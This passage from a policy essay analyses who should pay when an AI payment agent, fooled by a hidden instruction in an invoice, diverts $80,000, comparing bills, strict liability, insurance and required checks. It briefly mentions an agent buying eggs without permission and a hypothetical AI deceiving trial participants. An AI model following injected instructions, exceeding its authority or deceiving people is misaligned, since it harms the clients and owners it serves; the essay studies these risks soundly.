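Voluntary standards can still affect a lawsuit. The owner's lawyer could show the jury a NIST document that recommended approval for large payments and ask why the manager had ignored it. Courts could also use such a document to judge whether a developer's safeguards were reasonable under Hawley and Murphy's bill. The document would matter less under the AI LEAD Act, where only breaking a statute or regulation automatically makes a product defective. Its effect would also depend largely on how specific it was. A property manager couldn't tell from a recommendation to "verify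 agent actions" whether to approve every payment or just those to new accounts.

### Proposals and laws that reduce liability

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a bill in 2025 to protect developers from civil suits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors, lawyers and financial advisers. In return, developers would publish technical information about their models. According to NBC News, the immunity wouldn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and the bill leaves out self-driving vehicles. Lummis's office argued that developers face "unbounded legal risk even when trained professionals are using these tools".

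The idea makes sense if the professional can catch the mistake. A doctor can compare an AI's suggestion with the patient's symptoms before acting. But a professional has no such chance when an agent pays invoices by itself. Many states require property managers to hold a real estate licence, so a vendor might argue that its payment agent was a professional tool. If that argument succeeded, the owner would lose a claim that is already weak.

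Colorado also moved away from liability in 2026, when it removed the duty of care from its 2024 AI law. That duty would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. A company that completed the steps listed in the law, including risk assessments and notices to consumers, would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless evidence showed otherwise.

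The change does not affect the $80,000, because the duty concerned discrimination and only the state's attorney general could enforce it. It is still discouraging for anyone who wants to require checks on agents, because Colorado had written one of the few American AI laws that tied specific precautions to a legal presumption, and then dropped the duty that the presumption applied to.

### Which bill would help the client who lost $80,000?

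| Proposal | Who would be responsible, and for what | Standard | Required checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | Operators and developers, for hacking by agents | Recklessness for operators; lack of reasonable safeguards for developers | None named | Announced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers, for harm to third parties | Liability despite reasonable care | None reported | Draft, October 2026 |
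| AI LEAD Act (Durbin, Hawley) | Developers and agent vendors, for physical, property, financial and emotional harm | Negligence, broken promises or strict liability for defects | None, but breaking another safety law makes a product defective | Introduced 2025 |
| AI AGENT Act (Warner) | Companies offering consumer agents, for breaking duties to users | Care of a prudent person | Registration and records of actions | Introduced July 2026; sent to Senate Commerce Committee |
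| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Nobody | None | NIST standards, voluntary for most | Announced September 2026 |
| Conditional immunity (Lummis) | Protects developers of professional tools | No immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct | Publication of technical information | Proposed 2025 |

Sabin reported in September that AI bills had made little progress in this Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Durbin and Lummis are leaving the Senate, so other senators would have to take the lead on their bills, though Hawley could reintroduce the AI LEAD Act with a new partner.

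Of the bills with published text, only the AI LEAD Act would probably change who pays. An owner who is an individual could sue the vendor for the full $80,000 without proving that the vendor had been careless. That would matter most if the manager could not afford to repay the owner. If the manager could, the owner would already get the money back under current law, and the bill would mainly help the manager pass the loss on to the vendor.

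A landlord who owns the building through a company, as many do, might not be able to sue under the bill. The bill defines a claimant broadly enough to include companies, and one of its headings refers to harm to a "business or consumer". But the section that creates the right to sue mentions only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general.

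## Would strict liability work better than required checks?

In the invented example, a property manager that screens its mail and approves its payments has taken reasonable care, but its clients can still expect to lose $16,000 a year to thieves. Strict liability would make the manager pay for that loss, and no court would have to decide which checks were good enough. But unlike required checks, strict liability works only if victims can find out who harmed them and the defendant can pay.

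### The loss that remains after reasonable care

The standard economic comparison comes from *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. His later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), sets out the mathematics. Let x be what a firm spends on care, h the harm from an accident, and p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. The total cost of care and accidents is x + p(x)h. Let x* be the spending that minimizes this total.

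Under strict liability the firm pays for both care and accidents, so it chooses x*. It also chooses x* under negligence if courts set the standard of care at that level. Spending more would gain the firm nothing, because x* already protects it from liability, and spending less would make it liable for accidents, which would cost it more overall.

The rules differ in who pays for the accidents that happen anyway. For the property manager, the yearly figures are:

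| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and payment approval | Firm pays $7,333 | Firm pays $7,333 |
| Remaining expected loss | Clients bear $16,000 | Firm pays $16,000 |
| Firm's total cost | $7,333 | $23,333 |

The liability rule affects whether the firm uses an agent at all. Suppose the agent saves it $15,000 a year in bookkeeping, after the subscription. Under negligence, the firm gains $7,667 and keeps the agent, but its clients lose $16,000, so together they lose $8,333. Under strict liability, the firm would bear its clients' losses and end up $8,333 worse off. It would then either go back to a bookkeeper or keep the agent only for work where the savings exceed the expected losses.

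In Shavell's terms, a firm expands an activity until the benefit of doing a little more equals the cost. Under strict liability that cost is the cost of care plus the expected harm, x* + p(x*)h, but under negligence it is only the cost of care, x*, so the firm does too much. A court could correct this by asking whether the firm should have used an agent so heavily, but it would have to work out how much use was worthwhile.

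Bookkeepers also fall for forged invoices. If a bookkeeper would have lost $10,000 of clients' money a year that way, the agent would be the better choice by $1,667. A firm that was strictly liable for its agent, but liable for its bookkeeper only when the bookkeeper was careless, might still choose the bookkeeper. A strict rule for clients' money should therefore apply whether a person or a program makes the payment.

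Shavell's model also assumes that the injurer and the victim are strangers. But a building's owner can choose another manager or ask for a lower fee, though few owners would know enough about the agent to do so. The argument for strict liability is stronger for tenants whose Social Security numbers the agent might disclose, since they didn't choose the manager.

### What a court needs to know

A court applying negligence has to work out the best level of care and then find out what the defendant did, while a court applying strict liability needs only to know what harm the defendant caused. This is a considerable advantage with AI agents, because it is hard to judge whether a screening classifier was good enough.

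Suppose a court wrongly decided that a filter alone was reasonable care. Under negligence, the firm could use only the filter, leaving an expected loss of $32,000. Under strict liability, it would still spend $1,333 on payment approvals because they would save it $16,000.

Courts also can't observe some precautions. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court also can't tell whether a bookkeeper who approved a payment compared the account number with the old one. A firm that pays for every theft still has a reason to care whether the bookkeeper made that comparison.

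Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that negligence law requires only well-established precautions, while strict liability rewards companies for finding new ones. This matters for prompt injection because nobody has a complete solution. A vendor that had to pay for every successful injection would profit from a better defence even before any court or regulator knew about it.

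One disadvantage of strict liability is that it produces more claims, because victims can sue even when everyone was careful, although each claim should be simpler. Another is that victims who don't have to prove fault have less reason to find out what a company knew about its product. Ramakrishnan takes this second concern seriously but notes that the first suits against AI developers already contain detailed allegations of carelessness, which can increase the damages.

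### When several parties could have prevented the theft

The building's owner can do little to stop a diverted payment, but the manager, the agent vendor and the developer can each reduce the risk. If the vendor had to repay every theft, the manager could save $1,333 a year by dropping payment approvals, but this would raise the vendor's expected bill by $16,000.

The usual remedy is to reduce or refuse compensation to a claimant who was careless. A vendor could then refuse to repay a manager who had ignored its advice to approve payments. But the court would have to decide how careful the manager should have been, so strict liability would lose some of its simplicity. Shavell also proved that no liability rule based only on the parties' care can give all of them the right incentives about how much of an activity to do. Someone has to bear the loss that remains when everyone is careful, and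 anyone who doesn't bear it has too little reason to cut back.

One argument for making the deployer strictly liable is that it decides which accounts the agent can use, who approves payments and how much work to automate. The client also knows whom to sue. But a small deployer may be unable to pay, and it probably can't tell a good filter from a bad one.

The vendor can build one filter for all its customers and require approval by default. If the vendor were strictly liable, it would presumably add the expected loss to its price, so a property manager would still see the agent's full cost before buying. But with a single price, careful customers would help pay for the harm careless ones cause. To prevent that, the vendor would have to charge careless customers more or make approvals impossible to switch off.

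The developer can make the underlying model more resistant, which mattered more than screening in Anthropic's tests. But it doesn't know which accounts its customers' agents can reach, and it also sells the model for uses that involve no payments. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Anat Lior argues that leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy models should bear a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

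*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) proposes different rules for developers and deployers, and treats vendors as developers. Developers would generally be strictly liable, which would give them a reason to improve their agents, warn customers about weaknesses and make agents easier to supervise. Strict liability would not apply if the harm resulted from a deployer's informed choice, or if the agent produced large benefits for people who don't pay for it.

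Deployers would be liable for negligence, and held to a stricter standard the better they understand the agent. For an expert using a simple tool with clear warnings, that standard would be close to strict liability. Victims who had no choice about the agent could sue both the developer and the deployer.

Under this framework, a property manager who was clearly warned to approve payments but didn't would bear most of the $80,000, unless the vendor had hidden the danger, in which case the vendor would bear most of it. That seems fair, but it could reward managers for not reading the manual unless courts also considered what they should have known. Applying the exception for wider benefits would also require estimating an agent's value to society, which is at least as hard as judging a filter.

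Herbosch also suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would often make the developer strictly liable under existing American law. This would help less with prompt injection, because even well-trained models sometimes follow a stranger's instructions. American product liability would still not cover the owner's purely financial loss.

### Proposals aimed at catastrophes

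The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm if they had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a provisional threshold meant to cover only the largest systems. Catastrophic harm means any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people;
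- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

If several such developers had contributed to the model, a victim could recover full damages from any one of them. A developer that released a model for others to download and modify would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill would exempt independent deployers and agent vendors, but victims could still bring ordinary claims against them. The bill would also void contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability under it.

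*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives the institute's two reasons. Victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory, and developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can't fix the model. Both reasons also apply to the diverted invoice, but the bill doesn't cover it. It would take more than 12,500 thefts of $80,000 in a year to exceed $1 billion, and a court might not treat stolen money as property damage.

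The institute has also drafted the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), which would treat the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. That could help people an agent physically injures, but calling a model a product doesn't by itself remove the economic loss rule.

The catastrophic-harm bill relies on an old rule that imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. Agents that read strangers' text also remain risky even with reasonable care. But American courts generally apply the rule only to uncommon activities, and Ramakrishnan points out that they rarely apply it to companies that merely sell something dangerous.

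Shavell (2019) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts are wrong to exempt common activities, such as hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas, from strict liability. An activity isn't less risky because many people do it. Courts seem unlikely to change course for AI, though. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts probably wouldn't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they saw AI as socially useful. Legislation would be a more realistic route to strict liability.

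Weil supports strict liability more generally but worries that it fails for the largest disasters. No company can pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, so the threat of liability for one has little effect. Weil would therefore add punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives or coerces 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

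The same reasoning could apply to a payment agent that 10,000 firms use. If one hidden instruction could cause the theft of $80,000 from each firm, the total loss would be $800 million, enough to bankrupt many vendors. If a jury decided after the first theft that there had been a 1 percent risk of that total loss, it would add $8 million to an $80,000 claim.

Weil acknowledges that courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award a large multiple of the actual loss. Estimating the chance of a disaster that didn't happen is also difficult. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates before an accident has provided any evidence. The method also depends on smaller accidents happening first, and on the same precautions reducing both small and large harms.

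### Would it discourage useful AI or blame the wrong people?

Ramakrishnan's objection that developers would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit also applies to their choice of products. A developer might avoid consumer chatbots and sell only to businesses, or train its model to refuse ordinary questions about safe doses of medicine. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market.

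Weil answers that strict liability discourages a product only if its risks exceed the benefits its developer receives, and that in many cases the developer would respond by making the product safer. Weil would use subsidies to reward developers for the wider benefits. Herbosch would similarly use subsidies or insurance to spread part of the cost across society.

This objection is fairly weak for the property manager's agent, because most of the benefit from paying invoices faster goes to the manager, its clients and their contractors, and the firm can charge for it. If the agent can't cover the losses it causes, clients have little reason to subsidise it. The objection is stronger against making developers strictly liable for everything people do with a general-purpose model, since many of the model's benefits go to people who never pay the developer.

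Others object that it is unfair to make a careful firm pay for a criminal's theft. A firm that used every reasonable check may deserve no blame, but the building's owner did nothing wrong either and had less control over the agent. Strict liability doesn't require a finding of blame, and the firm can still pursue the thief. Britain's refund scheme already makes careful banks pay when criminals trick their customers.

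### Firms that cannot pay

A company that can lose only what it owns will ignore any harm beyond that amount. This weakens negligence rules too, but Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability probably gives companies worse incentives than negligence does when they might become insolvent.

Suppose the manager has only $15,000 that a court could take. With payment approvals but no filter, half of the injections succeed, so at one injection a year the manager expects to pay $7,500. Under strict liability, a filter would reduce this to $3,000. That saves only $4,500, so the manager wouldn't spend $6,000 on the filter. Under negligence, adding the filter would bring the manager up to reasonable care and end its liability. It would save the full $7,500, so it would buy the filter. With less than $12,000 to lose, the manager wouldn't buy the filter under either rule.

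The Future of Life Institute's bill has the same problem on a much larger scale. Its findings describe harms that no individual victim or deployer could absorb or insure against. A large developer could pay for $1 billion of property damage, but perhaps not for the deaths of thousands of people. Strict liability can still encourage precautions against the smaller catastrophes the bill covers, but it has much less effect on the worst ones.

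### Harms that nobody traces

Victims can't sue if they never learn that an agent harmed them. A diverted payment is fairly easy to notice because the money is missing and the bank has a record. But if an agent sends a tenant's Social Security number to a stranger, someone may use it to open a credit account two years later. The tenant may have no way of knowing which of many companies disclosed the number.

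Suppose victims traced only one in ten of the losses in the invented example. With approvals already in place, a filter would prevent another $24,000 of harm a year. It would reduce the firm's expected damages by only $2,400 under strict liability and $4,000 under negligence, so the firm wouldn't pay $6,000 for it. Courts could multiply damages by ten to correct this, but they would have to know how many harms go untraced, and the firm would have to be able to pay the larger award.

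### When a required check works better

A required check can apply before anyone is harmed. An inspector can confirm that a property management firm's bank won't release a payment to a new account until a person approves it. If the state can suspend the firm's licence for ignoring the requirement, the firm has a reason to comply even if it has no savings and no victim would identify it.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compares the two approaches using four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than regulators do. It can also cost less to run, because courts examine only cases where something went wrong, while regulators may have to inspect firms that would never have caused harm.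 Regulation works better when injurers can't pay or victims can't identify them.

For prompt injection, whether strict liability would work better depends on the check. Weil's preference for liability is persuasive for filters, because vendors probably know more about them than lawmakers do and attackers can make a required filter obsolete. The case for a requirement is stronger for approval of payments to new accounts. Banks have offered two-person approval for more than a decade, it costs little, and it works whether the false account number came from a hidden instruction or an ordinary forged invoice. Many small property managers also know less about prompt injection than the government agencies that have published advice on it.

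Weil accepts that regulation is good at making companies adopt well-established practices, but expects developers facing liability to adopt the worthwhile ones without being required to. That is plausible for a large developer, but much less plausible for a property manager with $10,000 in the bank.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell finds that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators don't know enough about each firm's risks and the threat of a lawsuit is often too weak. For example, a law could require approval for an agent's payments and rely on liability to encourage better filters.

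Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) point out in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that courts make mistakes, and that the risk of an unpredictable judgment can discourage useful businesses. They argue that meeting a safety standard should sometimes protect a company from liability completely and sometimes only reduce what it owes. Complete protection for the property manager would leave its clients to bear the remaining $16,000 a year, and the firm would have no financial reason to reduce it.

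## Can insurance cover these losses and enforce the checks?

Insurance could repay the building's owner even if the property manager has almost no money. But insurers designed most small firms' policies for human mistakes and ordinary computer crime, so the policies are poorly suited to a theft that fooled only the software.

### Which policy would pay the $80,000?

General liability insurance, which most small businesses carry, covers injuries, damage to physical property and a few other wrongs such as defamation. Money in a bank account isn't physical property, so this policy would pay nothing towards the $80,000. It would normally pay if the agent had shut off the heating and a burst pipe had ruined a tenant's furniture.

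Cyber insurance mainly covers data breaches and computer failures. The law firm Fenwick notes that these policies could cover breaches involving AI systems, so this policy might have paid if the agent had emailed the tenants' Social Security numbers to a stranger. Cyber policies often cover stolen money only under an optional section with a lower limit.

Professional liability insurance pays when a client sues over a mistake in the firm's work, and the owner's claim fits that description well. But these policies often exclude lost or stolen client funds, because insurers expect firms to cover those losses with crime insurance.

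Crime insurance usually covers money that a firm holds for others as well as its own, so it is the property manager's best hope. Whether it pays may depend on the policy's exact wording. Computer fraud cover typically applies when a criminal uses a computer to cause a transfer, and American courts have disagreed about whether a deceptive email is enough. In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018), a manufacturer sent about $834,000 to a thief whose emails posed as a supplier, and a federal appeals court made the insurer pay. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), an oil company paid a thief after confirming a supplier's new bank details by calling a number on the thief's letter. Another appeals court denied cover because it considered the thief's email incidental to payments that employees had approved. The property manager has a better argument than either company, because no employee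 made a decision between the thief's email and the payment.

Another common policy section, often called social engineering cover, typically pays when an employee relies in good faith on a false instruction. Here the thief deceived only software, which weakens the manager's claim. Insurers also commonly require the firm to confirm any change of bank details by calling a number it already had. A firm whose agent paid a new account without that call could lose its cover even if the policy treated software like an employee.

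Many crime policies also exclude property that the firm, or someone acting with its authority, voluntarily handed over after being tricked. The insurer could argue that the agent had the firm's authority to pay. The manager would reply that "someone" means a person, and courts usually read exclusions narrowly. An insurer could settle both arguments in advance by stating whether "employee" and "someone" include software acting for the firm.

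### How insurers have responded to AI

Insurers call a risk "silent" when a policy neither mentions nor excludes it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026, so insurers were mostly not charging for it. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures and certifies agents. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

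Many insurers are responding with exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, released three optional exclusions for general liability policies with effect from January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what each removes:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
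- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under cover for a firm's products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a trained system "with the ability to create content or responses", including text and code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An agent built on a language model fits that definition even when it adjusts a boiler. CG 40 47 could therefore leave the manager without cover for the tenant's ruined furniture.

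The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional liability and some related policies. It removes cover for any use of AI and for failing to identify content that a third party made with AI. Read literally, the exclusion could apply when a human bookkeeper pays a forged invoice that a thief wrote with a chatbot.

American regulators have approved more than 80 percent of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed, according to Trout and colleagues, but approval only allows an insurer to use a form. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that widespread adoption was likely but that no leading case yet showed how courts would interpret the exclusions. McMullin expects the first court fights to be over professional liability policies and policies covering company directors.

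Other insurers explicitly cover AI, either through an addition to an existing policy or through a separate one. The separate policies cover failures such as invented answers and leaked data, with limits of up to $50 million. That would be ample for a property manager, but the largest companies would want ten to a hundred times as much. Trout and colleagues also describe the policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

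### Certificates tied to cover

Some insurers want to see test results before they cover an agent. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, obtained insurance after its platform went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, including prompt injection and unauthorised actions, according to AI News. An even split would be about 417 tests per category. Even if an agent passed all 417, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.7 percent, and an attacker who adapts could make it fail more often than the tests did.

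ElevenLabs was certified under AIUC-1, a standard written by AIUC. The standard requires an agent to reach set scores in outside tests, which are repeated every quarter, and auditors also check the company's safeguards and procedures. ISO 42001, a better-known standard, requires a company to test its AI but sets no passing score. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, while revisions to ISO 42001 will probably take years.

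AIUC has a financial reason to write a demanding standard, since it insures some of the agents that pass, but it also earns more if more companies get certified. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser argues that the certificate's value will depend on its structure, its governance and whether the market accepts it.

The property manager could also switch off payment approvals that were on when the vendor's agent passed its tests. An insurer covering the manager would therefore need to know which settings the manager uses.

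### How an insurer can act as a regulator

Rune Kvist, a founder of AIUC, told Fortune (2025) that insurance is an alternative to both government regulation, which is "hard to get right", and voluntary promises that companies abandon. An insurer can refuse to cover a careless firm, charge it more, or require particular checks as a condition of cover.

In the invented example, full cover for clients' losses would cost the firm at least $16,000 a year if it filters its mail and approves its payments, or $32,000 if it only filters. If the insurer could see whether the firm approved payments, the firm would save $16,000 in premiums by spending $1,333 on approvals. Spreading losses over many firms doesn't reduce the average loss, so the firm might still give up an agent that saves it only $15,000 a year, as it might under strict liability.

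A firm insured against theft has less reason to carry out the approvals if the insurer can't see them. Economists call this moral hazard. One remedy is a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. Dropping approvals would raise the yearly chance of a theft from 20 to 40 percent. With a $10,000 deductible, that would cost the firm an extra $2,000 a year on average, so it would keep the approvals. The filter would be worth its $6,000 price only with a deductible of at least $20,000, which a firm with $15,000 in the bank couldn't pay.

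Policy conditions are stricter, because breaking one can end the cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber policy after a ransomware attack. The customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and it agreed to the cancellation. Such cases encourage customers to answer insurers honestly, but cancelling the cover can also leave an innocent third party with nobody able to pay them. A law that relied on insurance to compensate victims would have to make the insurer pay them first and then recover the money from its customer.

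### Did cyber insurers' requirements reduce losses?

Cyber insurance is the best test of this idea because it also involves attackers who change their methods. The evidence is mixed. Trout and colleagues point out that some insurers did far better than others when ransomware surged in 2020. The gap in loss ratios (the share of premiums that insurers pay out on claims) between the best and worst quartiles of large cyber insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. A survey of German businesses found that losses rose by about 70 percent over four years at insured firms, compared with 250 percent across the economy.

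Neither comparison proves that insurers made anyone safer. An insurer can improve its loss ratio by charging more or choosing customers who were already careful, and firms that buy cyber insurance may already take security more seriously. Trout and colleagues reasonably doubt that pricing alone explains the gap between insurers, but choosing more careful customers could still explain much of it. Woods, a computer scientist who studies cyber insurance, notes that some influential claims about how insurers change security rest on intuition or on self-reports from people in the industry.

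Studies of individual checks are more useful. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviewed 18 studies that compared security measures with real incidents. In a study of Microsoft accounts, multi-factor authentication cut the risk of a break-in by 99 percent. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared claims across whole organisations, the same measure had the weakest effect of the 11 examined. One explanation is that firms said they used it but left some accounts without it. The most effective measure was "hardening", which includes switching off features that attackers could use. Firms that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim.

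The review concludes that how a firm carries out a measure matters more than whether it has one, and that laws requiring specific measures are unlikely to reduce risk. The first conclusion fits agents well, because many Claude Code users had written permission rules that allowed almost any command. The second seems too broad, because some checks are much harder for a firm to carry out badly, such as a bank's refusal to release a payment until a person approves it.

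Later Marsh research also supports paying attention to quality. Recamara, in *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*, reports that organisations that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13 percent less likely to suffer a serious incident. The difference is modest, and firms that rehearse are probably more careful in other ways. According to Insurance Portal, Marsh's experts also stress that firms need to install security measures throughout the organisation and configure them properly.

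Insurers have had a clearer success in medicine. From the 1980s, American anaesthetists and their insurers studied old malpractice claims to learn what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15 to 25 percent less for cover. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many observers partly credit these efforts. But nobody was trying to defeat the anaesthetists' precautions. Insurance against crime can even encourage it if criminals learn that insured victims pay more readily.

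Insurers also have a reason to keep failures secret. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that some insurers have helped customers hide damaging information that could be used in a lawsuit. This secrecy makes it harder for other firms to learn which checks failed.

Estimates of how much cyber insurance pays conflict. Trout and colleagues cite a figure of 28 percent of an insured business's losses in the average breach. The broker Willis examined 5,500 claims and found that insurance adequately covered more than 95 percent of average data breach losses, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). Willis's clients may buy more cover than most firms, and firms are less likely to claim for losses their policies plainly exclude, so its figure may overstate what insurance typically covers.

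### One flaw, thousands of claims

Insurers have few past claims involving agents to learn from, and those claims go out of date quickly. A claim can take a year or more to affect prices, while vendors replace their models and attackers try new methods within months. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers base prices on tests of the customer's actual system and charge less for designs such as CaMeL, whose protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But test scores change with the test conditions, as Anthropic's did.

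Insurers can sometimes price a risk well without a long record of losses. Early nuclear insurers, whose engineers inspected the plants, expected one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report from the same period estimated one in every 20,000 years. But reactors at different sites seldom fail together, whereas agents at thousands of firms may run on the same model and could fail at the same time. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply more than 80 percent of the models that businesses use.

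Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 property managers, each with a 20 percent chance of an $80,000 theft in any year. If the thefts are independent, about 2,000 firms will claim each year, and the total will rarely be far from $160 million. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone finds an attack that works on every firm's agent before anyone can fix it. All 10,000 firms would then claim, for a total of $800 million. The table assumes that premiums equal average claims, and that investors want a 10 percent yearly return on any money the insurer keeps in reserve beyond those premiums.

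| | Independent thefts only | With a 1 percent chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $160 million | $166.4 million |
| Money needed to pay claims in 999 years out of 1,000 | About $170 million | $800 million |
| Reserve needed beyond premiums | About $10 million | About $634 million |
| Yearly cost of that reserve per firm | About $100 | About $6,300 |

The shared flaw raises average claims by only 4 percent, or $640 per firm. But it makes the reserve about 60 times as large, and each firm has to pay for that reserve every year. If the firms were spread evenly over three unrelated models, each with its own 1 percent chance of such a flaw, the insurer would need about $380 million in total. An insurer could therefore offer a discount to firms that use a less popular model, if that model is about as safe.

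Insurers currently deal with this danger by keeping limits low and excluding failures of the underlying model. That exclusion could remove most of the cover the manager wanted, because an insurer could call almost any successful prompt injection a failure of the model. The manager would reply that a missing payment approval caused the loss. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that adjusters often can't tell these causes apart without detailed logs, and suggest rerunning the same text on the model without the vendor's software around it. With a prompt injection, that test might show only that both the model and the software had failed.

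Insurers and customers could also argue about how many losses there were. If a thief used one hidden sentence to make a vendor's agents steal from 10,000 firms, and the firms all sued the vendor, the thefts might count as one event under the vendor's policy, with a single limit for all of them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two World Trade Center towers was one event or two.

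### Should the law make firms buy insurance?

The firms that most need insurance have the least reason to buy it because they have little of their own money to lose. A manager with $15,000 of its own money and a 20 percent annual chance of a theft expects to lose at most $3,000 a year, so it won't voluntarily pay $16,000 for a policy that mostly protects its clients.

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, like the insurance most drivers must carry. Motor insurance usually lets a victim collect something even if the driver has no savings. The paper also points out that responsibility will shift from drivers to manufacturers as cars drive themselves, which weakens the case for making each driver buy a policy. Similarly, a law might require the vendor of an AI agent to insure payments the agent makes.

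Compulsory motor insurance doesn't help victims when the driver is uninsured or can't be traced. In Britain, insurers jointly fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau to compensate these victims. A similar body could help a tenant who can't find out which company's agent disclosed their Social Security number, although the tenant would still have to show that an agent had done it.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A developer couldn't satisfy the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned. In Trout's view, insurers improve safety most when they cover catastrophes, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already discourage many smaller harms. Trout opposes a broad insurance requirement with low standards.

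Nuclear power is the main precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American plant operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a second layer of about $13 billion, and beyond that the government is involved. Because each operator might have to pay for another's accident, it has a reason to care how the others run their plants. The Act also limits the operators' total liability, so critics see it as a subsidy. A similar limit for AI could leave victims or taxpayers paying for the largest disasters.

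Neither nuclear insurance nor Trout's proposal would help with one stolen payment. For the building's owner, the main reason to make insurance compulsory is to be repaid, and any improvement in the manager's habits would be a bonus. The requirement would also give insurers power over who can use an agent. It would amount to a ban if insurers refused to cover payment agents, and would provide very little protection if they covered them only with the exclusions now spreading. Trout also considers the objection that compulsory insurance could crowd out direct regulation.

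A compensation fund could avoid that problem by paying victims without an insurer's approval or a finding of fault. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses such funds alongside ordinary liability and immunity for companies that meet safety conditions. In one of its examples, a journalist's agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31.43 on eggs without permission. Nobody would sue over that amount, but a fund might repay it cheaply. Since the late 1980s, the United States has compensated people injured by vaccines through a similar scheme, funded by a tax on each dose.

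A fund with equal contributions would do little to encourage checks. If 10,000 property managers shared the cost equally, one that stopped approving payments would save $1,333 a year and add $16,000 to the fund's expected payouts. Its own share of that increase would be $1.60. The fund could charge careless firms more, but like an insurer, it would need to know how well each firm carried out its checks.

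## What would a law requiring checks have to contain?

No published proposal seems to apply call-before-you-dig law to AI agents. The closest, Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, would require an agent to describe any high-risk action and get a person's confirmation before taking it. It would also require whoever controls the agent's records to keep them in a form that reveals tampering. Yao's standard would mainly bind developers, whereas call-before-you-dig laws give duties to the excavator, the utilities and the notification centre.

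A statute for the property manager's case could take confirmation and record-keeping from Yao, and duties on both sides and a presumption of negligence from New Jersey's one-call act. It would also need a short list of covered actions, a rule for confirming new accounts, duties for banks, and a service that shares warnings. These additions are original suggestions, and nobody has tested them or the combined statute.

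### Which agents and actions would it cover?

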